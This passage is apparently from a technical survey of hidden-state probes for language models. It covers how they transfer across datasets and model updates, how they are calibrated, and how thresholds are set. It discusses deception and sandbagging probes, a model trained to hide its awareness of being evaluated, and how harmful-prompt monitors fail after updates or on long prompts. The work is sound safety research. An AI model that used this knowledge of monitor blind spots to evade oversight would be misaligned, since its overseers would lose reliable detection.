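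This argument favours the probe over baselines that need much more compute, but not over TF-IDF on the prompt or fitted entropy, which are available just as early and need about as little compute. TF-IDF also works on models whose hidden states the user cannot access. The probe needs a better score than predictors with the same compute and timing to justify the access it requires.

A probe can also improve a text baseline when the two are combined. Subhnil and colleagues raised the AUC for correctness by about 0.04 by adding the probe's score to the text features. In the physics study, adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just included zero. The combined predictor had a worse Brier score and ECE than the probe alone, so its probabilities would need correcting before use.

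A user who only wants to know which requests will probably lead to a tool call may not need to know whether the probe detects a decision or a topic. The difference matters once the requests change, because a forecast based on topic fails when the topic no longer predicts the decision.

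## Why performance changes from one dataset to another

A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers before its final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained correctness probes to predict whether each of these answers is right, using the hidden state at the end of the passage that contains it. They did this for six models and four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH and AIME (competition mathematics, with AIME the harder) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). They then tested some of the probes on datasets they hadn't trained on. These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with ROC-AUC first and expected calibration error (ECE) second:

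| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 / 0.10 | – |

The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as AIME's own probe does, but its probabilities are off by 0.31 on average. On KnowLogic, the GSM8K probe has an ECE of only 0.10, but its AUC of 0.56 means it can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

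That low AUC is only partly a failure of transfer, because even a probe trained on KnowLogic reaches only 0.67 there. Of the fall from 0.82 to 0.56, about 0.15 comes from KnowLogic being harder to predict and 0.11 from using a probe trained on another dataset.

Zhang and colleagues describe their in-distribution ECEs as below 0.1, but three of the 24 are 0.13 or 0.14 and three more are 0.10. Four of these six are on AIME, where the test set has only 30 questions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's lowest Brier score is 0.11, also on AIME, but a predictor that always output 0.12 would score about the same, because the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12 per cent of the AIME test answers were right.

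The results also vary between models. When probes trained on KnowLogic are tested on AIME, ECE ranges from 0.05 to 0.31 across the six models. When probes trained on MATH are tested on GSM8K, AUC is at least 0.82 for five models and 0.55 for the sixth, QwQ-32B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probes transfer between some mathematical datasets but not reliably between mathematics and logic.

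### What later studies found

For correctness, the most encouraging results come from probes that see only the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them on five other datasets. They compared them with a text baseline, a classifier trained on embeddings of the same questions. These are the AUCs averaged over their six models:

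| Test dataset | Probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text baseline does slightly better than the probe on the training dataset and worse on most of the others. This suggests that the probe relies less on the topics and phrasing of trivia questions, which would be easy to miss in a test on TriviaQA alone. In mathematics, the probe fails on word problems that take several steps, but it still predicts well whether the model will get simple sums right.

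Detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is closer to predicting behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether ten linear probes, all built on the original model, could predict the symbol from hidden states. This table shows two of the probes. One was built from pairs of prompts that state whether the model is under test or in real use, and the other from reasoning in which the original model did or didn't mention being tested. Both use a position just before the reasoning.

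| Benchmark | Probe from prompt pairs | Probe from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The score of 0.931 on BBH probably has little to do with evaluation awareness. Every BBH prompt in the study starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. At the start of the reasoning, the same kind of probe scored 0.427 on BBH. The low scores elsewhere aren't due to the dataset alone, because the training labels and the model's weights also differed from those in the test.

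Answerability probes predict whether a question can be answered, not what the model will do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for the model Gemma 2 on 2,000 reading-comprehension questions. The probes were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time on held-out questions of the same kind. At one layer they also did well on equations with missing variables, but poorly on questions about the ages of celebrities and made-up people. "Unanswerable" means something different in each dataset. In the reading questions the passage lacks the answer, while in the celebrity questions the model has no information about the person.

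Deception probes, which classify a finished response as honest or deceptive, show the largest drop. One test covered five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The average AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to another dataset.

Some of those transfers were much worse than guessing. Role-play probes had AUCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, with standard errors below 0.02. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the probe's direction has reversed, and it consistently scores deceptive responses lower than honest ones. If nobody notices the reversal, the probe is more harmful than one that does no better than chance. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUC of 0.157 into 0.843, but finding out that the sign needs changing requires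 labelled examples from the new dataset.

### Directions that belong to one dataset

A linear probe scores a hidden state by its position along one direction, w. Let Δ be the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes in a new dataset. If the hidden states in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction, then

AUC = Φ(‖Δ‖ cos θ / (√2 σ))

where θ is the angle between w and Δ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose ‖Δ‖ is three times σ. A probe that points exactly along Δ has an AUC of 0.98. With a cosine of 0.3 the AUC is 0.74, at a right angle it is 0.5, and with a cosine of −0.3 it is 0.26. The information is equally available in all four cases, and only the probe's direction differs.

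*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) measured these angles for correctness probes on seven datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between the datasets. Across all pairs, cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the probes transferred, so the angle explained about a third of the variation in transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) in five models, and found no pair with a cosine above 0.31.

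These figures don't prove that each task has its own representation of correctness, because probes fitted to different samples of a single dataset can also point in different directions. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, for example, two ridge-type probes had a cosine of only 0.29. To interpret a low cosine between probes from different datasets, we also need the cosine between probes fitted to two halves of one dataset.

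Azizian and colleagues have stronger evidence from a test that doesn't depend on angles. They combined the probe directions from six datasets, using labels from a seventh to find the weights that worked best on it. The combination still performed worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so at least part of the useful direction lay outside what the other six probes had learned.

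Even so, a dataset can contain a direction that transfers to other datasets, but an ordinary probe may not find it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. They found the top 100 principal components of the role-play hidden states, which are the directions along which the states vary most, and restricted the probes to a few of these components.

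| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden-state dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

In all three rows, the weights come only from role-play data. For the last row, Yoo and Skapars added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new dataset. They treat this as an upper bound, since a user with those labels could train a new probe. For the middle row, a language model read the role-play examples at each end of every component and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. This method uses no data from the new dataset, and closed 78 per cent of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading but only 25 per cent on sandbagging.

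Picking the components that the role-play probe weighted most didn't help, which suggests that the probe relies heavily on features specific to role-play. The study covers one model, one layer and one training dataset, so the method needs to be tested more widely.

Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the five small models tested, and in that test its role-play probe scored 0.157 on sandbagging, compared with 0.606 in the other. The two tests used different layers, and Yoo and Skapars used one that an earlier analysis had found best for transfer. Other details may also have differed, but a direction that is reversed at one layer isn't necessarily reversed throughout the model.

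### Wording and format

Some probes fail because they learned a feature of the text that was correlated with the label in training. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses based on supplied documents. The target is whether a response contains a hallucination (a claim the documents don't support), so it is closer to correctness than to a decision. The benchmark mixes question answering, summaries and data-to-text, which turns structured data into prose. For Llama 2 7B, 86 per cent of data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 52 per cent of answers and 46 per cent of summaries.

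ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internals, had an overall AUC of 0.73. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else has an AUC of 0.71. Within each task, ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Most of its overall score could therefore come from recognising the task, as with the pooled scores for physics problems in the previous section.

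Data-to-text prompts are easy to recognise because they contain JSON, a structured data format. A linear probe on Llama's hidden states detected them with an AUC of 1.0. This cue doesn't help on a dataset without JSON. A logistic regression trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on the whole benchmark but 0.51 on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

Particular words can have the same effect. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that classify requests as malicious or harmless, which is a property of the prompt. Simple classifiers that count short word sequences did about as well as the probes. In controlled experiments, the probes depended more on trigger words and how a request phrases its instruction than on whether the request was harmful.

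But not every change of wording matters. Heindrich and colleagues reworded the instruction around their reading questions in five ways, for example replacing "passage" with "excerpt", and the answerability probes did about as well as before. All the training prompts had used the same instruction, so it couldn't have helped the probes separate the classes. A word can mislead a probe when it correlates with the label in the training data but not in later data.

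### Prompt length

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, again a property of the input rather than a decision by the model. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then hid attack requests among entire code repositories in prompts that could approach a million tokens.

| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
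|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The averaging probe and the attention probe both fail because a short request has little weight among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. According to the paper's text, the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but the figures show that it misses attacks and raises almost no false alarms.

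Taking the maximum avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem. If each harmless token has a probability ε of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a prompt of n tokens is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one in ten million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.01 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 8.6 per cent for 900,000. The probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens shows this pattern, with false alarms on 0.3 per cent of short harmless prompts and 7.8 per cent of long ones.

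Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed its problem, so the hidden states contained the information, but this training took 22 times as much compute. Attention within windows of ten tokens worked almost as well without any long training prompts.

### A different base rate

If the outcome becomes rarer but a probe's average probability stays the same, the probe becomes overconfident, even if its ranking doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues' results for the KnowLogic probe fit this well. R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 44 per cent of answers right in the KnowLogic training data, compared with about 12 per cent in the AIME test set. A probe that still gave AIME answers an average probability of 0.44 would have an ECE of at least 0.32, and the observed value is 0.31.

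The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has different base rates. It got 21 per cent of KnowLogic answers right in the training data and about 15 per cent of AIME answers right in the test data, and the probe trained on KnowLogic has an ECE of only 0.05 on AIME. On GSM8K, where the model got about 63 per cent right, the same probe has an ECE of 0.36.

Differences in base rate don't fully explain the calibration error. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the base rates on KnowLogic and AIME are close, at 57 and about 53 per cent, but the ECE is 0.22. That test had only 104 answers, so sampling noise alone could produce an ECE of about 0.10, but probably not 0.22.

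Probes can also adjust partly to a new base rate. On AIME, the GSM8K probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B has an ECE of 0.25. Since ECE is never smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate, the probe's average prediction on AIME is at most about 0.37, compared with around 0.7 on GSM8K. Because the probe already gave the harder problems lower scores, though not low enough, the full odds correction for the change in base rate would overshoot.

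### Text the model did not write

Researchers often reuse responses from one model to train probes on another, because generating and labelling new ones is expensive. In the deception test on five small models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the responses. The small models only processed the text, so their hidden states couldn't contain any intention of their own to deceive.

The probes still separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly within the sandbagging dataset, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 even for the 1-billion-parameter model. They must have picked up something in the finished text, perhaps its style or format. Such features can easily differ between datasets. For instance, role-play responses are free dialogue, while sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions.

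The test didn't include responses that the small models had written themselves, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from using another model's text. Another model's responses also can't provide the labels for a decision probe, because those labels should record what the probed model itself does.

### Small test sets and unlucky seeds

Scores can also differ by chance. About 38 of the 323 AIME answers from R1-Distill-Llama-8B were correct. If the answers were independent, an AUC of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.04. But they come from 30 questions, and the correct ones may come from only a few of those, so the actual standard error is probably larger. Probes trained on three different datasets scored 0.69, 0.76 and 0.81 on AIME, but these gaps may not reflect real differences between the datasets.

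The choice of training examples also affects performance. When Heindrich and colleagues trained probes on ten different samples of the same reading-comprehension dataset, the probes' accuracy on other datasets varied strongly. Most of the test sets had hundreds or thousands of questions, so the variation reflects real differences between the probes rather than measurement noise. The probes had similar directions, and all did well on the original dataset. But small differences between directions can have little effect on familiar questions and a large effect on questions whose hidden states vary in other ways.

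A nonlinear probe's performance also depends on the random seed that sets its starting values. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each type of probe with 100 seeds. Choosing the best seed on validation data lowered test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.039 between the simplest and best types of probe. The choice of seed therefore can't explain the large failures on long prompts, but it can change which of two similar probes does better. After seed selection, the chosen probe beat its closest competitor in only 51 per cent of simulated comparisons.

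A transfer result from a single trained probe is weak evidence. Retraining the probe on different samples and with different seeds shows how much the score varies for the same pair of datasets, and bootstrapping over the test questions shows how much the choice of questions adds to that variation.

### Finding the cause

Researchers can distinguish between most of these explanations by training a new probe on labelled examples from the new dataset, using the same layer, token position and classifier, and comparing it with the old probe.

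| Result on the new dataset | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new probe also ranks poorly | The information is missing, faint or in another position, or the outcome is hard to predict |
| Both rank well, but the old probe's probabilities are wrong | The base rate or the spread of scores has changed |
| The new probe ranks well and the old one is near 0.5 | The old probe's direction doesn't carry over |
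| The old probe is well below 0.5 | Its direction has reversed |
| The old probe's score changes with the training sample or seed | The training data don't determine how it behaves on the new dataset |

Retraining a probe on the new dataset shows whether the hidden states lack the relevant information or the old probe missed it. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the new deception datasets, and these probes scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the hidden states contained the information and the role-play probe had missed it.

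In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for probes that classify supplied statements as true or false. They added typos, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or put the words in an unusual order, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. On one dataset, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96 on the original statements and fell as the text became less like ordinary English. New labels can't fully repair a probe in that case, because true and false statements have become harder to tell apart.

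**Recalibration alone** is a less demanding test. It leaves the probe's weights unchanged and uses some of the new labels to adjust its probabilities, for example with Platt scaling. If this brings the Brier score close to that of a retrained probe, the ranking had transferred and only the probabilities were wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, but their AUCs show where it could work. The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as AIME's own probe does, so recalibration might be enough there. Recalibrating the GSM8K probe on KnowLogic would mostly push its predictions towards the base rate.

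Comparing the two probes' directions can support a diagnosis but isn't enough to establish one. A cosine near zero suggests that the datasets call for different directions if probes trained on two halves of the same dataset give a much higher value. A high cosine doesn't guarantee transfer, as the answerability probes show. A direction's effect on the model doesn't guarantee it either. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, the probe from prompt pairs was near chance on three of four benchmarks, yet pushing hidden states along its direction raised the share of replies with § from 5 to 41 per cent on a set of harmful requests.

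Even without labels, hidden states can show that a dataset is unfamiliar to a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved harmful-content probes between curated prompts and real conversations, while also changing the model. The probes scored 65.1 when going from curated prompts to real conversations and 79.6 in the other direction. In the lower-scoring direction, the new examples were further from the reference examples in the training data. This distance doesn't show whether the probe's ranking is wrong or its probabilities are too high.

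Researchers can estimate how well a probe will do on a new dataset, before anyone has labeled it, by **holding out whole datasets**. With seven datasets, they train on six, test on the seventh, and repeat until each has been the test set. A random split of the pooled data can't replace this, because examples from every dataset then appear in both the training and test sets.

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets to predict whether a model's answers were correct, then tested them on a seventh. These probes did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh dataset itself, so a varied training set was not enough. A more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a gate that selects among them, did no better than a linear one.

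Results need to be reported separately for each held-out dataset, because an average can hide poor results on some of them. Azizian and colleagues also used the six training datasets to set a threshold that should let through at most 30 per cent of wrong answers. On the held-out datasets it let through 25 per cent on average, but 47 per cent or more in a fifth of the tests. A stricter method reduced the average to 9 per cent but accepted only 24 per cent of the right answers.

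As with any test data, the held-out dataset must not be used to choose the layer, the components, the threshold or the correction to the probabilities.

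## What happens when the model or its reasoning budget changes

Updating a model can change its hidden states for every prompt, including those the probe was trained on, whereas testing the probe on a new dataset changes only the prompts. An update can also change the model's decisions.

### Why a probe belongs to one version of a model

A linear probe relies on each number in a hidden state keeping the role it had in training. For example, the invented calculator probe from the first section has weights (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and a constant of −0.2. It gave a 0.62 probability of a call for the hidden state (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and 0.11 for (−0.5, 1.0, 1.5).

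Suppose an update adds (0.5, 0, −0.5) to every hidden state. Both weighted sums rise by 1, so the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.25. The prompts stay in the same order, but the probabilities are too high if the model still calls the calculator as often as before.

Suppose instead that the update swaps the first and third numbers in every hidden state. The probabilities become 0.08 and 0.87, which reverses their ranking. The hidden states contain as much information as before, and swapping the probe's first and third weights would restore its original predictions.

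### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often routine updates damage a probe's ranking. Duan trained linear probes for four monitoring tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The tests covered twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training samples per probe, for a total of 2,520 test cells after excluding updates unavailable for Gemma.

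Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The others used LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains small matrices and adds them to the original weights. These matrices can stay separate or be merged into the weights. QLoRA trains them on a quantised model. A drop counts as large if the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

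| Update | Large drops | Median change in AUC | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 43.3% | −0.037 | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | −0.038 | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | −0.057 | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large to be chance, though the 2,520 cells come from only 84 combinations of model, task and update. The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA figures average over three training sets (general instructions, safety and privacy), while the QLoRA figures come from the safety set alone. Some of QLoRA's extra damage could come from the training data.

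The rate of large drops also depended on the task. It was 57 per cent for probes that detect personal data, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for the refusal probes. These rates include the quantised models, which make up a third of the cells but account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. In models that were only fine-tuned, at least 82 per cent of the personal-data probes had a large drop.

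Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow feature of the text that fine-tuning easily displaces, and notes that some of the fine-tuning directly targeted it. The personal-data probes were also the weakest before fine-tuning, with a median AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes. When a probe separates two classes by a wide margin, the hidden states can shift further before its ranking changes.

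These probes mostly classify prompts rather than forecast actions. Even the "refusal" probe learned to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar, and its labels don't record whether the model refused. Its stability therefore doesn't show that a forecast of refusals would stay accurate after safety training, because that training can change which prompts a model refuses.

### Did the information move or disappear?

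Duan trained new probes on the updated models' hidden states in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. For example, if an update had lowered a probe's AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, a typical new probe would reach about 0.898. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the information to other directions rather than erasing it.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect truth in successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model. New probes trained for each version made fewer errors on the versions with further training than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels. Leask and Al Moubayed found that when probes transfer poorly from a base model to a fine-tuned one, part of the reason is sometimes that fine-tuning has transformed the hidden states in a simple way.

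### Realigning the hidden states

If the information has only moved, it may be possible to map the new hidden states back to the old ones and keep the probe. Duan tested such a repair, which needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and save the hidden states at the probe's layer and token. Call them hᵢ and h′ᵢ for prompt i.
2. Find a matrix A for which Ah′ᵢ is as close as possible to hᵢ, on average over these prompts.
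3. For each new prompt, compute h′ with the updated model and give Ah′ to the old probe.
4. Test the repaired probe on labelled prompts that played no part in fitting A.

Duan doesn't specify how to fit A. One option is ridge regression, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses to connect different models. It minimises

Σ ‖Ah′ᵢ + c − hᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

where c is a constant vector and λ sets the strength of the L2 penalty. The repair adds no computation in use, because w·(Ah′ + c) equals (Aᵀw)·h′ + w·c. The result is an ordinary linear probe with new weights and a new constant. In the swap example, A would exchange the first and third numbers.

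Duan tried the repair on 216 cells, and it succeeded on all 111 that needed it. The standard for success was lenient, because a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or end up above 0.70. The AUCs of the personal-data probes are more convincing. They had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the repair brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Fitting A on mismatched pairs of hidden states made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on the correct pairing.

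*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) had similar success on a harder problem, moving probes for properties such as toxicity from one Qwen model to other models. Ridge maps fitted without labels gave AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97, while maps restricted to rotations scored below 0.75.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* trains a probe on the angles between each hidden state and the hidden states of several hundred fixed examples. Once a new model has processed the same examples, the probe can be used on it without fitting a map between the two models. On binary-choice exam questions, probes that predict the correct option had an AUC of 0.96 after moving to a different model, about the same as ordinary probes trained on that model. On binary-choice questions that invite misconceptions, their AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary probes.

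### Calibration after an update

Duan used the original probes' ECE to help predict which probes would deteriorate, but reports no ECE after an update or a repair. The paper's claim that no repaired probe needed "score calibration" rests on AUC alone, so it doesn't show that the probabilities were right.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested some updates on two datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one, but AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

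False alarms increased most when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, rising from 1.0 to 15.1 per cent of harmless prompts. If the scores were normally distributed and only their mean moved, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce this rise. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74 to 37 per cent. Duan's AUC criteria would have flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

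Realignment didn't reliably correct the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tested 27 cases, including some with models they had fine-tuned themselves. The rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge maps and in 13 with rotations. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked better. It brought the average rate to within 2 per cent of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it.

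False-alarm rate and calibration error are different measures, but a shift in a logistic probe's scores also changes its probabilities, so it can affect both. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. In that study, further training mostly shifted all the scores together, which preserved their ranking but worsened calibration. The study also shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can work for every update.

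### When the model's behaviour changes too

Duan's labels stay valid after the model changes because a harmful prompt is still harmful, but a decision probe's labels may become wrong. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse a prompt that it used to answer. If realignment perfectly reproduced the old model's hidden state, the probe would predict that the model will answer, which is no longer true. The evidence for realignment therefore may not apply to decision probes, particularly when the update was meant to change the decision.

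Whether a model answers correctly also changes when it learns new facts. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) studied this in successive versions of open models, using confidence estimates other than simple probes. One estimate was the probability the model gave to its own answer. For Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* trivia questions, this estimate had an AUC of 0.886 over all questions, almost equal to the 0.890 of a predictor trained on the new versions.

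On only the questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong, the AUCs were 0.760 and 0.825. Most questions have the same outcome in both versions, so a predictor can score well on the full set even if it follows the changes poorly. For example, an estimate based only on a question's difficulty would do well overall but fail on every question the model had since learned to answer.

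### More reasoning effort

A model's reasoning-effort setting can also affect forecasts, even though the weights stay the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict, before any reasoning, whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem. The target was correctness, defined as whether the most common of five sampled answers was right. As reasoning effort rose from low to high, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent.

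The accuracy figures are for MATH alone, where AUC didn't fall, while the AUC figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME competition. The table adds AMC (nearly 3,000 test problems from another school competition) and a TF-IDF text baseline. Each cell gives the value at low effort, then at high effort.

| Test set | Accuracy | AUC of probe | AUC of TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.771 → 0.783 |
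| GSM8K | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.670 → 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.602 → 0.339 |
| AMC | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 → 0.691 | 0.692 → 0.625 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. The model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems at high effort, so the AUC of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.2. AMC, which isn't part of the average, provides much better evidence that success became harder to predict.

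These probes haven't gone stale, because the researchers trained a new one for each effort level. There are three main explanations for the fall.

**The outcome depends on later reasoning.** If longer reasoning makes the correctness of an answer more random, even the best forecast made before generation gets worse. This would also explain why the text baseline declined on AMC and GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report how often the five answers to a problem include both right and wrong ones, which would show how random correctness is.

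**Failures become rarer.** A lower failure rate doesn't itself change AUC, but it leaves the probe fewer failures to learn from. If failure rates in the training data matched those in the test data, the AIME probe had about 227 failed problems to train on at low effort and 22 at high effort. Training the low-effort probe with only 22 failures would show how much this affects AUC.

Extra reasoning may also change which problems the model fails. If it solves the problems that looked hardest, the remaining failures are harder to distinguish from the problems the model gets right. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in correctness probes applied during the reasoning. The probes' average performance fell as the reasoning got longer because mostly hard problems remained, but it was nearly constant among problems of similar difficulty.

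This could also explain why AUC held up on MATH. At high effort the model did slightly better on AIME than on MATH, although AIME is much harder. Many of the "failures" on MATH may therefore be correct answers in a format the automatic checker didn't recognise, and a probe could predict these failures from the type of question.

Lugoloobi and colleagues favour the explanation that the signal becomes nonlinear, but the two-layer network's advantage at high effort came entirely from AIME. When they predicted success rates rather than yes/no outcomes on AMC, the network did much worse at high effort, with a rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

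Probes most likely seem to predict success less well at higher effort because different problems fail and there are fewer failures to learn from. The hidden states still describe the problems well, since probes predicted how hard humans find them about equally well at low and high effort, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.83. The coding results also support this explanation, since more effort raised the success rate only from 77 to 79 per cent and the probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.69.

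A low-effort probe would also be poorly calibrated if used at high effort. If its average forecast on AMC stayed at the low-effort success rate of 60 per cent while the model solved 84 per cent of the problems, its ECE would be at least 0.23. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report this test or any calibration scores.

### When to check a probe again

A probe needs a full check after any fine-tuning, added adapter or new model release. A smaller check is probably enough after quantisation, but the evidence for that covers only how the probe ranks cases, not the probabilities it gives. The probe also needs checking after changes to the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings or reasoning effort, because these can alter the hidden states, the decisions or both, even if the weights stay the same.

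The easiest check is to run stored prompts through the updated model and compare the probe's scores with the old ones. Shire and Kim counted how many harmless prompts exceeded the old threshold, which let them identify 94 per cent of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved and correctly clear 89 per cent of the others. Duan shows that features of the original probe and the type of update can help decide which of many probes to test first.

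A decision probe can give the same scores after a model update and still be wrong, because the model may now act differently on the same prompts. Checking this requires new labels, which come from running the updated model on a sample of those prompts with its normal settings. Tool calls need no human labelling. With 400 prompts and a call rate near 50 per cent, the observed rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between the average forecast and the observed rate would be clear evidence that the probabilities need correcting. The same labels can be used to check whether the probe still ranks prompts well, which determines whether to adjust its probabilities or train a new probe.

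## Acting on a prediction: thresholds, deferral and early stopping

Suppose a probe gives a 15 per cent chance that an agent is about to delete files the user still needs. Whether to pause the agent for a human check depends on how disruptive a needless pause would be and how much damage the deletion would do.

### From costs to a threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the true probability of the event is q, pausing has an expected cost of (1 − q)F and carrying on has an expected cost of qM. Pausing is cheaper when

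q > F / (F + M)

If a needless pause wastes £1 of someone's time and a wrongful deletion costs £9, the threshold for pausing is a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful deletion, so a 15 per cent chance justifies a pause.

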